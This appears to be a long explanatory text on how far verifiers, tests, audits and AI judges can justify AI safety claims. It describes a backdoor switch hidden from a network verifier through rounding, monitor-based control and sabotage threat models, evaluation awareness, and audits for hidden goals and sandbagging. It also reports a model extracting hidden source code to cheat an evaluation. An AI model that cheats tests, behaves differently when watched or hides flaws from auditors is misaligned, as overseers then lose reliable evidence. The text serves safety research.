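Computers approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and they round after every operation. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵⁴ + 1 rounds to 2⁵⁴. A computer that evaluates

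2⁵⁴ + 1 − 2⁵⁴

from left to right therefore gets 0. If it first subtracts 2⁵⁴ from 2⁵⁴ and then adds 1, it gets 1, the correct answer. Software libraries and graphics processors add numbers in different orders for speed, so the same network can give slightly different scores on different machines.

A proof about the exact network can still cover the deployed one if the margin is large enough. Suppose the verifier proves that the exact margin is at least L, and rounding on the deployed machine changes the margin by at most E. If L > E, the deployed margin is positive. In the two-neuron example, L is 0.1 and ordinary rounding errors are many millions of times smaller. Verifiers that ignored rounding checked only whether L was positive, and their calculation of L was also subject to rounding.

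Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker could exploit this even when the network was fixed and the attacker controlled only its input. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates a network into linear constraints with a yes-or-no variable for each neuron whose state is uncertain, and passes them to a commercial solver. The attack had three steps:

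1. They darkened a natural image until MIPVerify only just declared the network robust there.
2. They searched the permitted region around this image for the input with the smallest margin.
3. They made random changes of around 10⁻⁷ to that input until rounding errors pushed the margin below zero.

The experiments used two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small color photographs, with 32 images for each and five PyTorch implementations of the same mathematical operation. Of the 320 combinations, 82 yielded an input that changed the classification even though MIPVerify had ruled out such inputs. The attack succeeded at least once on every implementation. The fastest implementation, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 cases.

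Jia and Rinard chose images close to the limit of what MIPVerify would certify, so these numbers don't show that a quarter of the verifier's results were wrong. CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. However, when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, they could make CROWN give wrong results too.

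Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also assumed an attacker who designs the network, as when a supplier submits one for certification. They built a neuron whose maximum value was ω − ω + 1, where ω was at least 2⁵⁴. Their deployed network added the 1 last and got the right answer. The solvers behind MIPVerify lost the 1 to rounding and treated the neuron as always off. Zombori and colleagues tried 500 versions of the neighboring part of the network with each of 17 values of ω, and all three solvers they tested missed the counterexample every time.

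They then used this neuron as a hidden switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. If the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifted its answer by one digit. That pixel is black in every image of the standard data set, so ordinary tests did not reveal the switch. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.1 could always turn it on, so the true error rate under attack was 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

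Zombori and colleagues proposed a simple defense, which is to change every weight at random by about one part in a billion before verification. This hardly affects ordinary networks, but it stops the two copies of ω from canceling exactly. About half the time, the change disables the switch permanently. Otherwise, the verifier can detect the switch, and did so for 98.3% of test images in one experiment. Either outcome is useful if the certifier approves the altered network instead of the one submitted. The defense targets only this trick, and Zombori and colleagues expected others to exist.

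A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The exact result then lies within its bounds, but the deployed network's result may not. In the sum above, a verifier that subtracts first gets the exact answer, 1, while a deployed network that adds first still outputs 0. An attacker can build a network that uses such a sum to detect the machine's order of operations, then behaves well under one order and badly under another. To rule this out, the verifier would have to cover every order and precision that the deployed system might use, which is a much harder calculation.

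The company could instead change the network to fit the model. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting its numbers to multiples of fixed steps. If every exact result is a multiple of some step, and the accumulated error is always less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. Every machine then computes the exact result, but developers have to train the network to work with coarser numbers.

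### Testing the verifiers

Ordinary programming errors can also make a verifier unsound, and they are hard to notice. When a verifier reports that a network is robust and nobody finds a counterexample, the result may be correct or the counterexample may be hard to find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with test problems whose networks were trained to have known counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find. A verifier that reports robustness on one of these problems must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records that the α,β-CROWN team then proposed a version of the benchmark for the field's annual competition.

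*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the next competition. α,β-CROWN won against twelve other tools. On the main set of benchmarks, it reported proofs of 1,982 properties and counterexamples to 1,182.

The organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the organizers accept a counterexample only after running it through the network. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, they accept a claimed proof. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, which encourages caution, but the 1,982 proofs are still unrefuted claims that nobody checked independently.

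Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers listed as incorrect or as missing a required counterexample.

| Tool | Overall place | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 13 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 94 |
| nnenum | 11 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 2 |
| CORA | 6 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |

The counts combine two kinds of failure, so we can't tell from them how many false proofs each tool produced. Agate was also an early, unfinished version. Vibecheck, which came second, is not on the list. Its makers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that people create largely by telling an AI system what they want. Its absence from the list is encouraging, but a false proof from Vibecheck would be listed only if another tool had found a counterexample.

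Rounding complicated the judging too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the formal requirements only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample could overturn a proof only if it met the requirements with no tolerance when the organizers ran the network in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes neural networks. If the input was valid but the output missed by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but other tools' scores did not change. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but still dependent on the software used.

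### Verifiers that produce proofs

A verifier can supply a proof for a separate program to check, as Lean's tactics do for its kernel. For the two-neuron network, a counterexample would have to satisfy three inequalities:

1. x − h₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0, because the margin is not positive.
2. h₂ − 0.5x ≤ 0, because h₂ lies on or below the line 0.5x.
3. −x ≤ 0, because x is not negative.

If we multiply the third inequality by 0.5 and add all three, the terms in x and h₂ cancel, leaving 0.1 ≤ 0. This is false, so there is no counterexample. The multipliers 1, 1 and 0.5 are a certificate, which a short program can check with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found them. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

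The checker must also confirm the second inequality, which describes a neuron. Since the graph of h₂ only bends upward, comparing h₂ with the line at x = 0 and x = 1 is enough. If the verifier split the problem into cases, it must supply a certificate for each case, and the checker must confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

Omri Isac and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in 2022. Researchers have since worked on certified checkers, written in a proof assistant that can also prove them correct. With such a checker, the large, heavily optimized verifier is no longer part of the trusted base. A bug in the verifier like those that *SoundnessBench* exposed could cause a failed check but not a false certificate.

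Few verifiers had reached this stage by 2026. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs from all competitors is a longer-term goal. Even with a certified checker, the certificate for the two-neuron network is a proof about exact numbers, so the company still needs a bound on the deployed network's rounding error.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed applying this kind of reasoning to an AI system's effects on the world. Its framework has three components. The scales in the table simplify the paper's longer lists of levels.

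| Component | What it must deliver | Weakest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain | assumptions left implicit in the training data | a model proved to follow from basic physics, or a guarantee for all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | a mathematical description of acceptable effects | none | everything people might want in every context |
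| Verifier | a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification in the world model | no quantitative guarantee | a formal proof |

The intermediate levels are more realistic. A world model might be a simulator that developers have trained and cannot inspect, or, at a higher level, a model of causes and effects that human experts have checked in full. The guarantee may be a probability. If W stands for a world model and δ for an acceptable risk, the verifier might show that

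for every W in a chosen set, the probability of harm in W is at most δ.

Using a set of models is one way to handle uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The guarantee applies to the real world only if some model in the set describes that world well enough.

Critics doubt that anyone could establish this, for reasons that extend Fetzer's objection to a much larger system. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the dangers people worry about most are the hardest to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, one would need an extremely detailed model of the human body and accurate measurements of its current state. A more general objection is that a system may encounter something new. A self-driving car may meet a kind of vehicle that did not exist when its designers wrote the world model, and nothing guarantees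 that its sensors and software will recognize the vehicle as new.

Supporters of the framework answer that the world model does not need to predict everything. It can be permissive, like the model in which any program may change a link at any moment. It can also cover only a narrow task in a controlled setting. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model and hand control to a simpler, safer system when they do not match.

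This answer is convincing for some tasks but not others. A more permissive model is easier to believe, but less can be proved with it. If a world model allows any DNA sequence to have any effect, it certainly includes the truth, but no sequence can be proved safe. The monitor can only react to differences that its sensors detect, and it has to detect them before the harm is done. A robot arm can stop when an object isn't where the model predicts, but a company can't take back a dangerous organism it has released.

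A model that matched the system when the system was certified may also stop matching it after a software update, or after the company lays off the staff who kept the two consistent. Supporters could reasonably describe their goal as safety under stated assumptions, and measure progress by how much they reduce those assumptions.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Dalrymple designed. Its early work included mathematical languages in which people and AI systems could write world models and specifications. The framework needs such tools, but they do not show that a world model for a complicated task will be adequate. Kang and Kim, writing in late 2026, still call guaranteed safe AI a set of proposals. Their examples of completed work are much older and narrower: the verification of an operating-system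 kernel and of a compiler, both published in 2009.

The 2026 verification competition gives some idea of what neural network verifiers can do. One benchmark used six image classifiers and allowed changes of between 1/255 and 8/255 per pixel. Of its 60 problems, 18 came from those that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds each. The networks were far smaller than a modern language model, and the property being verified was far simpler than "never causes a write outside the workspace".

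The coding agent's company can avoid verifying the agent's network by proving something about the guard. Its world model then has to describe file operations on one kind of server, which is manageable. Kang and Kim point out that engineers can check every path from a system to the outside if the paths are finite in number and can be listed, and that the remaining risk is a list that does not match the system. The company could reduce that risk by generating the list from the running server instead of the design documents, regenerating it after every update, and having the operating system refuse any write that arrives by an unlisted path. It would then rely on the operating system to enforce the refusal, an assumption that many other people also test every day.

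## Tests, AI judges and other empirical instruments as premises

Engineers can prove a theorem about the file-access guard because they can define an outside write precisely. Nobody has a comparable definition of deceiving a developer or helping someone build a weapon, so a developer who claims a frontier model won't do these things has to measure its behavior. The safety case then relies on empirical instruments (tests, benchmarks, audits and AI judges), and a reader has to decide how far to trust each one.

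### Inability, control and trustworthiness

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments for the safety of an AI system into four kinds:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system could not cause the harm under the restrictions its developer has imposed.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but will not.
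- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe.

The coding agent's company cannot argue from inability, since any agent that can write files can write one in the wrong place. The guard supports a control argument. The 10,000 test tasks support a trustworthiness argument, provided that the company ran them with the guard off, because with it on the agent would have had no real opportunity to write elsewhere.

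An inability argument about, say, biological weapons has these parts:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the ways in which the model or its users could cause the harm.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks that are safe to run and that the model would have to master before it could carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has fine-tuned it on demonstrations by people.
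4. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will not acquire the ability while it is in service.
6. The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the model and its users will be.

Only the model's failure on the proxy tasks is a test result. Clymer and colleagues write that researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability. Fine-tuning can fail because the demonstrations use a different strategy from the one the model would use, because there are too few demonstrations, or because a very advanced model resists the training. Developers can add a margin of safety by showing that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks. This margin shrinks as models improve, and Clymer and colleagues expect a system that could automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous abilities.

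A trustworthiness argument starts from the premise that a system behaves well wherever evaluators can judge its behavior reliably, and adds the premise that it will continue to behave well. The
second premise can fail when a rare input that testing missed appears in service, where there are many more inputs. It can also fail when conditions change. For example, a system that has learned to please its graders behaves well while they can tell good work from bad, but may behave differently on work they cannot assess.

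Clymer and colleagues propose handling rare failures with redundancy. If an agent's action causes harm only when the agent and two separate monitoring models all fail, occasional independent failures are tolerable. The developer then has to rule out anything that could make all three fail together, such as similar training data or a single malicious prompt that affects every model that reads it.

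Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a finished system at deployment. In established safety engineering, engineers maintain the case throughout the system's life and use it to inform the design. A developer who starts measuring only when the model is finished has fewer ways to respond to a bad result.

### Deferring to another AI

Deference to AI advisers is the clearest case of relying on a stronger tool that nobody has verified. Clymer and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually become too complex for people to assess, and that people will then have to ask other AI systems whether a system is safe. The argument's premises are that the advisers can judge safety at least as reliably as human decision-makers, and that they consistently do so when they can.

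Clymer and colleagues think evaluators could establish the advisers' capability by watching them work. Showing that the advisers are honest requires a separate trustworthiness argument, with all the difficulties of such arguments. Developers would most want an adviser's opinion on questions they cannot answer themselves, such as whether thousands of pages of research show that a system is safe, so they could not check those opinions against known answers.

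When mathematicians use set theory to prove Peano arithmetic consistent, they rely on a stronger theory, but people can at least read its fixed list of axioms. A large neural network used as an adviser has no such list, so a skeptic cannot examine its assumptions separately from its conclusions.

Clymer and colleagues suggest reaching strong advisers in small steps. People check a weak system, the weak system helps them check a slightly stronger one, and so on, so that nobody has to trust a system on tasks very different from those it was tested on. This resembles the chain of agents that approve their successors, except that each approval here is a fallible judgment, so errors can accumulate along the chain. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues considered existing AI systems far from credible enough for important decisions.

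Deference on a small scale is already common. Clymer and colleagues point out that a control argument in which one model monitors another usually assumes that the monitor is reliable. The coding agent's company makes the same assumption when it accepts the AI judge's report of no outside writes. The company could avoid this assumption by having an ordinary program compare the disk before and after each task. No such program exists for claims about honesty or intent, so AI judges are harder to replace there.

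### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most detailed attempt to justify trust in a system that people cannot fully check. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research. The danger is that the agent sabotages this research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data center.

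The company trains the agent by having two models debate. One, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The debate follows a single line of dispute down to a small question, which a human judge, or a model that imitates one, decides. The models receive rewards according to the outcome. The hope is that against a capable opponent, honesty is the best strategy. The safety case then makes four claims:

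1. Training has brought both models to an approximate equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing how it plays.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. In service, the fraction stays below a slightly larger number ε, because the company keeps judging the agent's actions by debate and retraining it.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

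The fourth claim depends on the agent taking fewer bad actions than sabotage requires. Suppose sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions, the agent performs 1,000 actions in each run, and ε is 1%. The expected number of bad actions is then about 10 per run, which is too few even if the agent chooses the worst possible ones. Five runs could reach 50 if they coordinated, so the argument also requires the resets to prevent coordination.

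The second claim is harder to support because nobody can compare the system's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead compare them with the output of a hypothetical procedure, M, which explores every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. Nobody could run M in practice. The developer must prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and give reasons to think that M's answers are true. M therefore serves as a stronger principle, much as a stronger theory does in a consistency proof.

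| What the safety case needs | What the sketch offers |
|---|---|
| Training can find near-best play in a realistic time | a theorem about a simpler kind of game |
| The main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that training would reward | a hunch, with the box for evidence left blank |
| No exploration hacking has occurred | research ideas, but no known method |
| A debater cannot win with a false argument whose flaw is too costly for either side to find | a new debate protocol and a proof still to come |
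| Small errors in the probabilities do not change M's answers | nothing, with the box for evidence left blank |
| Human judges have no large systematic bias | trial debates, whose results can be checked against the truth only in fields such as mathematics |
| The model that imitates the judges does so faithfully | tests meant to show that it is incapable of scheming |

The last row uses an inability argument about the judge as part of a trustworthiness argument about the agent. Buhl and colleagues doubt that the inability argument will work for sufficiently capable judges, and hope that whatever prevents the agent from scheming will also prevent the judge from scheming. The agent and its judge would then depend on the same safeguard.

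Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques and expect good human input to be one of its hardest parts. For now, the sketch is mainly useful to researchers, who can see which missing result would support which claim.

### What 10,000 clean tasks show

Let p be the probability that the coding agent writes outside its workspace on a task. If the tasks are independent and resemble those the agent will meet in service, the probability that n tasks all pass without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 tasks, this falls to 5% when

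(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 10,000 = 0.0003.

The company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.0003. This means if the rate were higher, fewer than one test campaign in 20 would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.0003 may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the company had reason to believe before testing.

Now suppose the judge notices only a fraction d of violations. The rate of reported violations is dp, so the bound becomes

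p ≤ 3 / (d × 10,000).

If the judge catches half, the bound doubles to 0.0006. If it catches one in ten, the bound is 0.003.

Even with a perfect judge, the result is modest. If customers run a million tasks a month, a rate of 0.0003 means 300 outside writes a month. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the company would need three million clean tasks. A 2024 paper on frontier safety cases by Buhl and colleagues gives an example in which risk is unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ or more. Showing by observation alone that the risk is lower would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. Developers who set thresholds like this have to rely on arguments about capability or control.

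The calculation also assumes that the agent treats a test like any other task. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, threatens this assumption. If the agent recognizes 90% of the test tasks as tests and behaves well on those however it usually behaves, only the other 1,000 tasks show its usual behavior, and the bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.003. If it recognizes all of them, running more tasks of the same kind won't lower the bound.

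METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed what it called substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. The model also cheated openly. METR found this mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behavior and so would probably detect worse behavior too. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

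### What a clean audit shows

An audit looks for a hidden flaw in the model itself, such as a secret goal that training has produced. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has one. The audit finds 90% of real flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. It finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flaw remains is

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%.

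If the audit finds only half of real flaws, the probability is 0.10 / 0.86, or 11.6%. The two audits produce identical reports, so a reader needs to know the detection rate to tell which probability applies.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption, and a recent experiment measured much higher rates. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (October 2026) tested an AI auditor that received a model's instructions and a sample of its answers, but no list of possible flaws. Given samples of 50 answers from a version of Llama 70B that nobody had given a hidden flaw, the auditor failed to clear the model in 47% to 92% of draws, depending on the instructions. The rate was highest when the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal. The auditor then usually reported a made-up goal of maximizing user engagement.

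| Detection rate (assumed) | False-alarm rate | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% (assumed) | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5% (assumed) | 11.6% |
| 90% | 47% (measured) | 4.5% |
| 90% | 92% (measured) | 23.8% |

In the bottom row, the clean audit raises the probability of a flaw above the original 20%, because the auditor clears 10% of flawed models and only 8% of sound ones. False alarms waste time, and they also reduce the value of a clean result, because an auditor that reports a flaw in almost every model rarely clears the sound ones.

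### Flawed tests and contaminated benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. To solve a problem, a model must change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 older problems and remove the faulty ones. OpenAI also used such measurements to track dangerous capabilities under its safety framework.

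OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not include. One test, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

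The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, and faulty tests are one cause of such trouble. The figure corresponds to about 82 problems with faulty tests, or 16% of the 500. But three expert reviews of each problem had missed these faults.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible from the description. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model named a required parameter and the software release that had introduced it. To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, while a judge model labeled how much they revealed. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

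Tests that reject correct work make a model look less capable, while leaked answers make it look more capable. The first fault is the dangerous one for an inability argument, because a developer may take the lowered score as evidence that the model is weak.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, using a pipeline that examined the models' failed attempts to look for faults in the tasks.

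### A measurement that depends on how one counts cheating

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with these attempts:

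| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and they measure different things. A model may cheat because it cannot do the task honestly or because cheating is easier, and the record of the attempt does not show which. The test suite also had too few hard tasks. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more.

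METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own instrument contributed little to it, and readers have to trust OpenAI's measurements as well. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR states that the review did not change its conclusions, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

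### An index rated by the models it describes

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most specific level. Claude investigated how people and AI systems did the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation on a scale from 0 to 5. By August Claude was "leading" about 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

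Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Using two Claude models guards against occasional slips, but does little to correct a misunderstanding that both share, for example about how much a human's correction mattered. Such an error could make the 26% too high or too low. If Anthropic used the same raters and instructions throughout, the rise from under 1% in February is better supported, because a constant bias would affect both months.

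Asking employees instead would also have problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, refers to METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys.

### Checking an instrument against known answers

The company could check its AI judge by having people regrade a random sample of the records it passed, but this check is weak when violations are rare. If people read 300 of those records and find no violations, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of the passed records contain one. The company wanted to support a bound of 0.03%, which is more than 30 times lower.

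Testing the judge on known positives is more efficient. The company could insert 50 outside writes into test records and count how many the judge reports. If it reports all 50, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the judge catches at least 94% of writes like these. The bound on the violation rate then rises only slightly, from 0.0003 to 0.00032. Because the new bound relies on two 95% claims, confidence in it could be as low as 90%.

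Researchers test audits of whole models in the same way. They train a model to have a particular flaw, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Clymer and colleagues call such models testbeds. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 testbeds, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues also built an AI agent that investigates the models with a choice of auditing tools, so researchers can repeat an audit many times.

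Human auditing games are harder to repeat. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared ten models, and another team, working blind, tried to identify those that deliberately performed below their ability. The paper gives no detection rate, because ten models and one team of auditors were too few, and the auditors could not play again once they knew the answers. Several promising methods were used only after the game ended. Even a team that caught all ten of ten planted flaws could claim with 95% confidence only that its detection rate was above 74%. In the audit example, the probability that a flaw remains could then be as high as 6.4%.

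### Planted flaws and natural ones

A detection rate measured on planted flaws applies to natural flaws only if both are equally easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same behaviors by different methods and found that auditors' success varied greatly. Models that had learned a behavior from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and training the models to resist questioning made audits harder still. A flaw that arises by accident during ordinary training could therefore be easier or harder to find than any of the planted ones.

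Some planted flaws barely show in a model's behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts chosen to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven models met both criteria. An audit that found the flaw in exactly those seven would appear to have a 54% detection rate, even though it had found every flaw that was clearly present.

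Excluding the other six also limits the evidence, because the seven remaining models are the ones whose flaws are most visible, at least to someone who knows the trigger. The paper reports that its own auditing method worked on all seven, but a natural flaw might appear in only one response in a thousand.

The coding agent's judge has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it catches 99% of writes to a path plainly outside the workspace and none of the writes that go through a link. If the engineers insert only violations of the first kind to test the judge, they will measure a detection rate of 99%. If half of the agent's real violations go through links, the true detection rate is about 50%, and the bound on violations is 0.0006 after all.

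Natural flaws can also be easier to find than planted ones. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly overtly, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to conceal their behavior. The company could add every outside write found during deployment to the judge's set of known positives, which would make the set more realistic over time. The set would still lack the kinds of violation that neither the judge nor anyone else has detected.

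## Whether an unverified premise defeats the justification

The coding agent's company relies on Lean's kernel to check a proof and on an AI judge to read the records of 10,000 test tasks. It has not demonstrated that either one is reliable. A skeptic could turn this against the whole assurance case:

1. An argument gives its conclusion no more support than its premises have.
2. Each argument in the case has a premise that some tool is reliable.
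3. Nobody is justified in relying on a tool that nobody has verified.
4. Verifying a tool takes a tool, either the same one or another.
5. So the company never reaches a tool that it is justified in relying on, and its conclusion has no support.

This argument would also rule out thermometers, pocket calculators and eyesight. *Epistemology, Circularity in*, an encyclopedia article, describes a reply that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found in Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore. They held that people know roughly what they think they know, and that any criterion implying otherwise must be mistaken. The reply gives good reason to think that one of the argument's lines is false, but it does not identify which one. It also does not help with new tools, because nobody knows that a new AI judge works in the way people knew that thermometers worked before any philosopher asked how they knew.

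Line 3 is the weakest. "Verified" can mean that somebody has demonstrated that the tool is reliable, or only that there is good reason to believe it is. Line 4 is plausible if "verified" means demonstrated, but line 3 is plausible only if good reason is enough, and good reason need not come from a further demonstration.

### Where a chain of reasons can go

Philosophers have three classical answers to a regress like this one. Foundationalists say the chain can stop at beliefs that do not depend on further arguments for their support. On this view, the company could stop at a premise that an engineer can confirm by looking, such as "the disk listing shows no new file outside the workspace". It could not stop at just any premise, because labeling a premise an assumption gives no reason to believe it.

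Coherentists say that beliefs can support one another by fitting together, so on their view the company could cite the agreement between Lean's kernel, a second checker and the tests. The Goal Structuring Notation does not allow a goal to support itself, so the company cannot draw mutual support as a loop, but it can include the agreement as evidence. The strength of this evidence depends on how easily the tools could have disagreed. Five copies of the same judge model, for example, will agree about most records whether they are right or wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

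Infinitists accept an endless chain in which no reason repeats. Peter Klein, who revived this view, requires only that a further reason be available whenever one is needed. An assurance case on this model would never be finished, and its owners would have to answer each new challenge as it came. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) objects that nobody can carry out a demonstration with infinitely many steps. He also doubts that people have infinitely many kinds of source to draw on, and thinks they will soon return to one they have already used. Logic does supply an endless chain of theories, each of which proves the previous one consistent. But each theory also assumes more than the one before, so a doubter has more to doubt at every step.

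A fourth answer, contextualism, goes back to Charles Peirce and John Dewey. They held that people justify a claim against background beliefs that nobody is questioning at the time, though people can question them on another occasion. Engineers mostly work this way. The guard's reviewers take Lean's kernel as given while Lean's developers look for faults in it. A belief stays in the background only until someone has a special reason to question it, as Lean users had in July 2026.

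### Being justified and being able to show it

Alston thinks contextualists notice only the activity of justifying a belief and overlook the state of being justified. For example, the way a colleague looks and talks may justify a person in thinking he is angry, even if that person can't say which signs led to the belief.

Alston also argues that justification can't always require a justified belief that one's source is reliable. Suppose that seeing a tree in good light justifies believing in the tree only if one also justifiably believes that seeing trees in good light is reliable. By the same reasoning, the sight and that belief together would require a further justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on. At some point a condition has to be enough by itself, and Alston sees no reason why seeing the tree in good light can't be that condition.

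If he is right, line 3 is false when "verified" means "demonstrated". This helps the company less than it helps a person looking at a tree, because an assurance case is meant to show other people that a system is sound. A company that is justified in trusting its judge but can't say why has nothing to put in the case.

Alston argues that no belief can be fully reflectively justified, which would require someone to have shown that the belief is justified and to have done the same for every premise used along the way. People can make the case for any particular belief as strong as they like, but they can't do this for all their beliefs at once. A reviewer may therefore challenge any premise in the company's case, but can't reasonably ask the company to defend every premise without taking anything for granted.

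### Circular support

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an epistemically circular argument as one that defends the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. In Alston's example, someone lists many beliefs that people formed by looking, checks each one by looking again, finds that 97% were true, and concludes that eyesight is reliable. The conclusion is not one of the premises, so the argument does not beg the question in the ordinary way. But anyone who accepts the premises is already trusting eyesight in practice.

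Alston concludes that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first being justified in believing that sight is reliable, they can be justified in believing the premises, and the inference from them is legitimate. But the argument cannot persuade someone who really doubts eyesight, since that person would reject the premises. An assurance case has to persuade regulators and customers who may doubt the tools, so this is a serious defect even on Alston's view.

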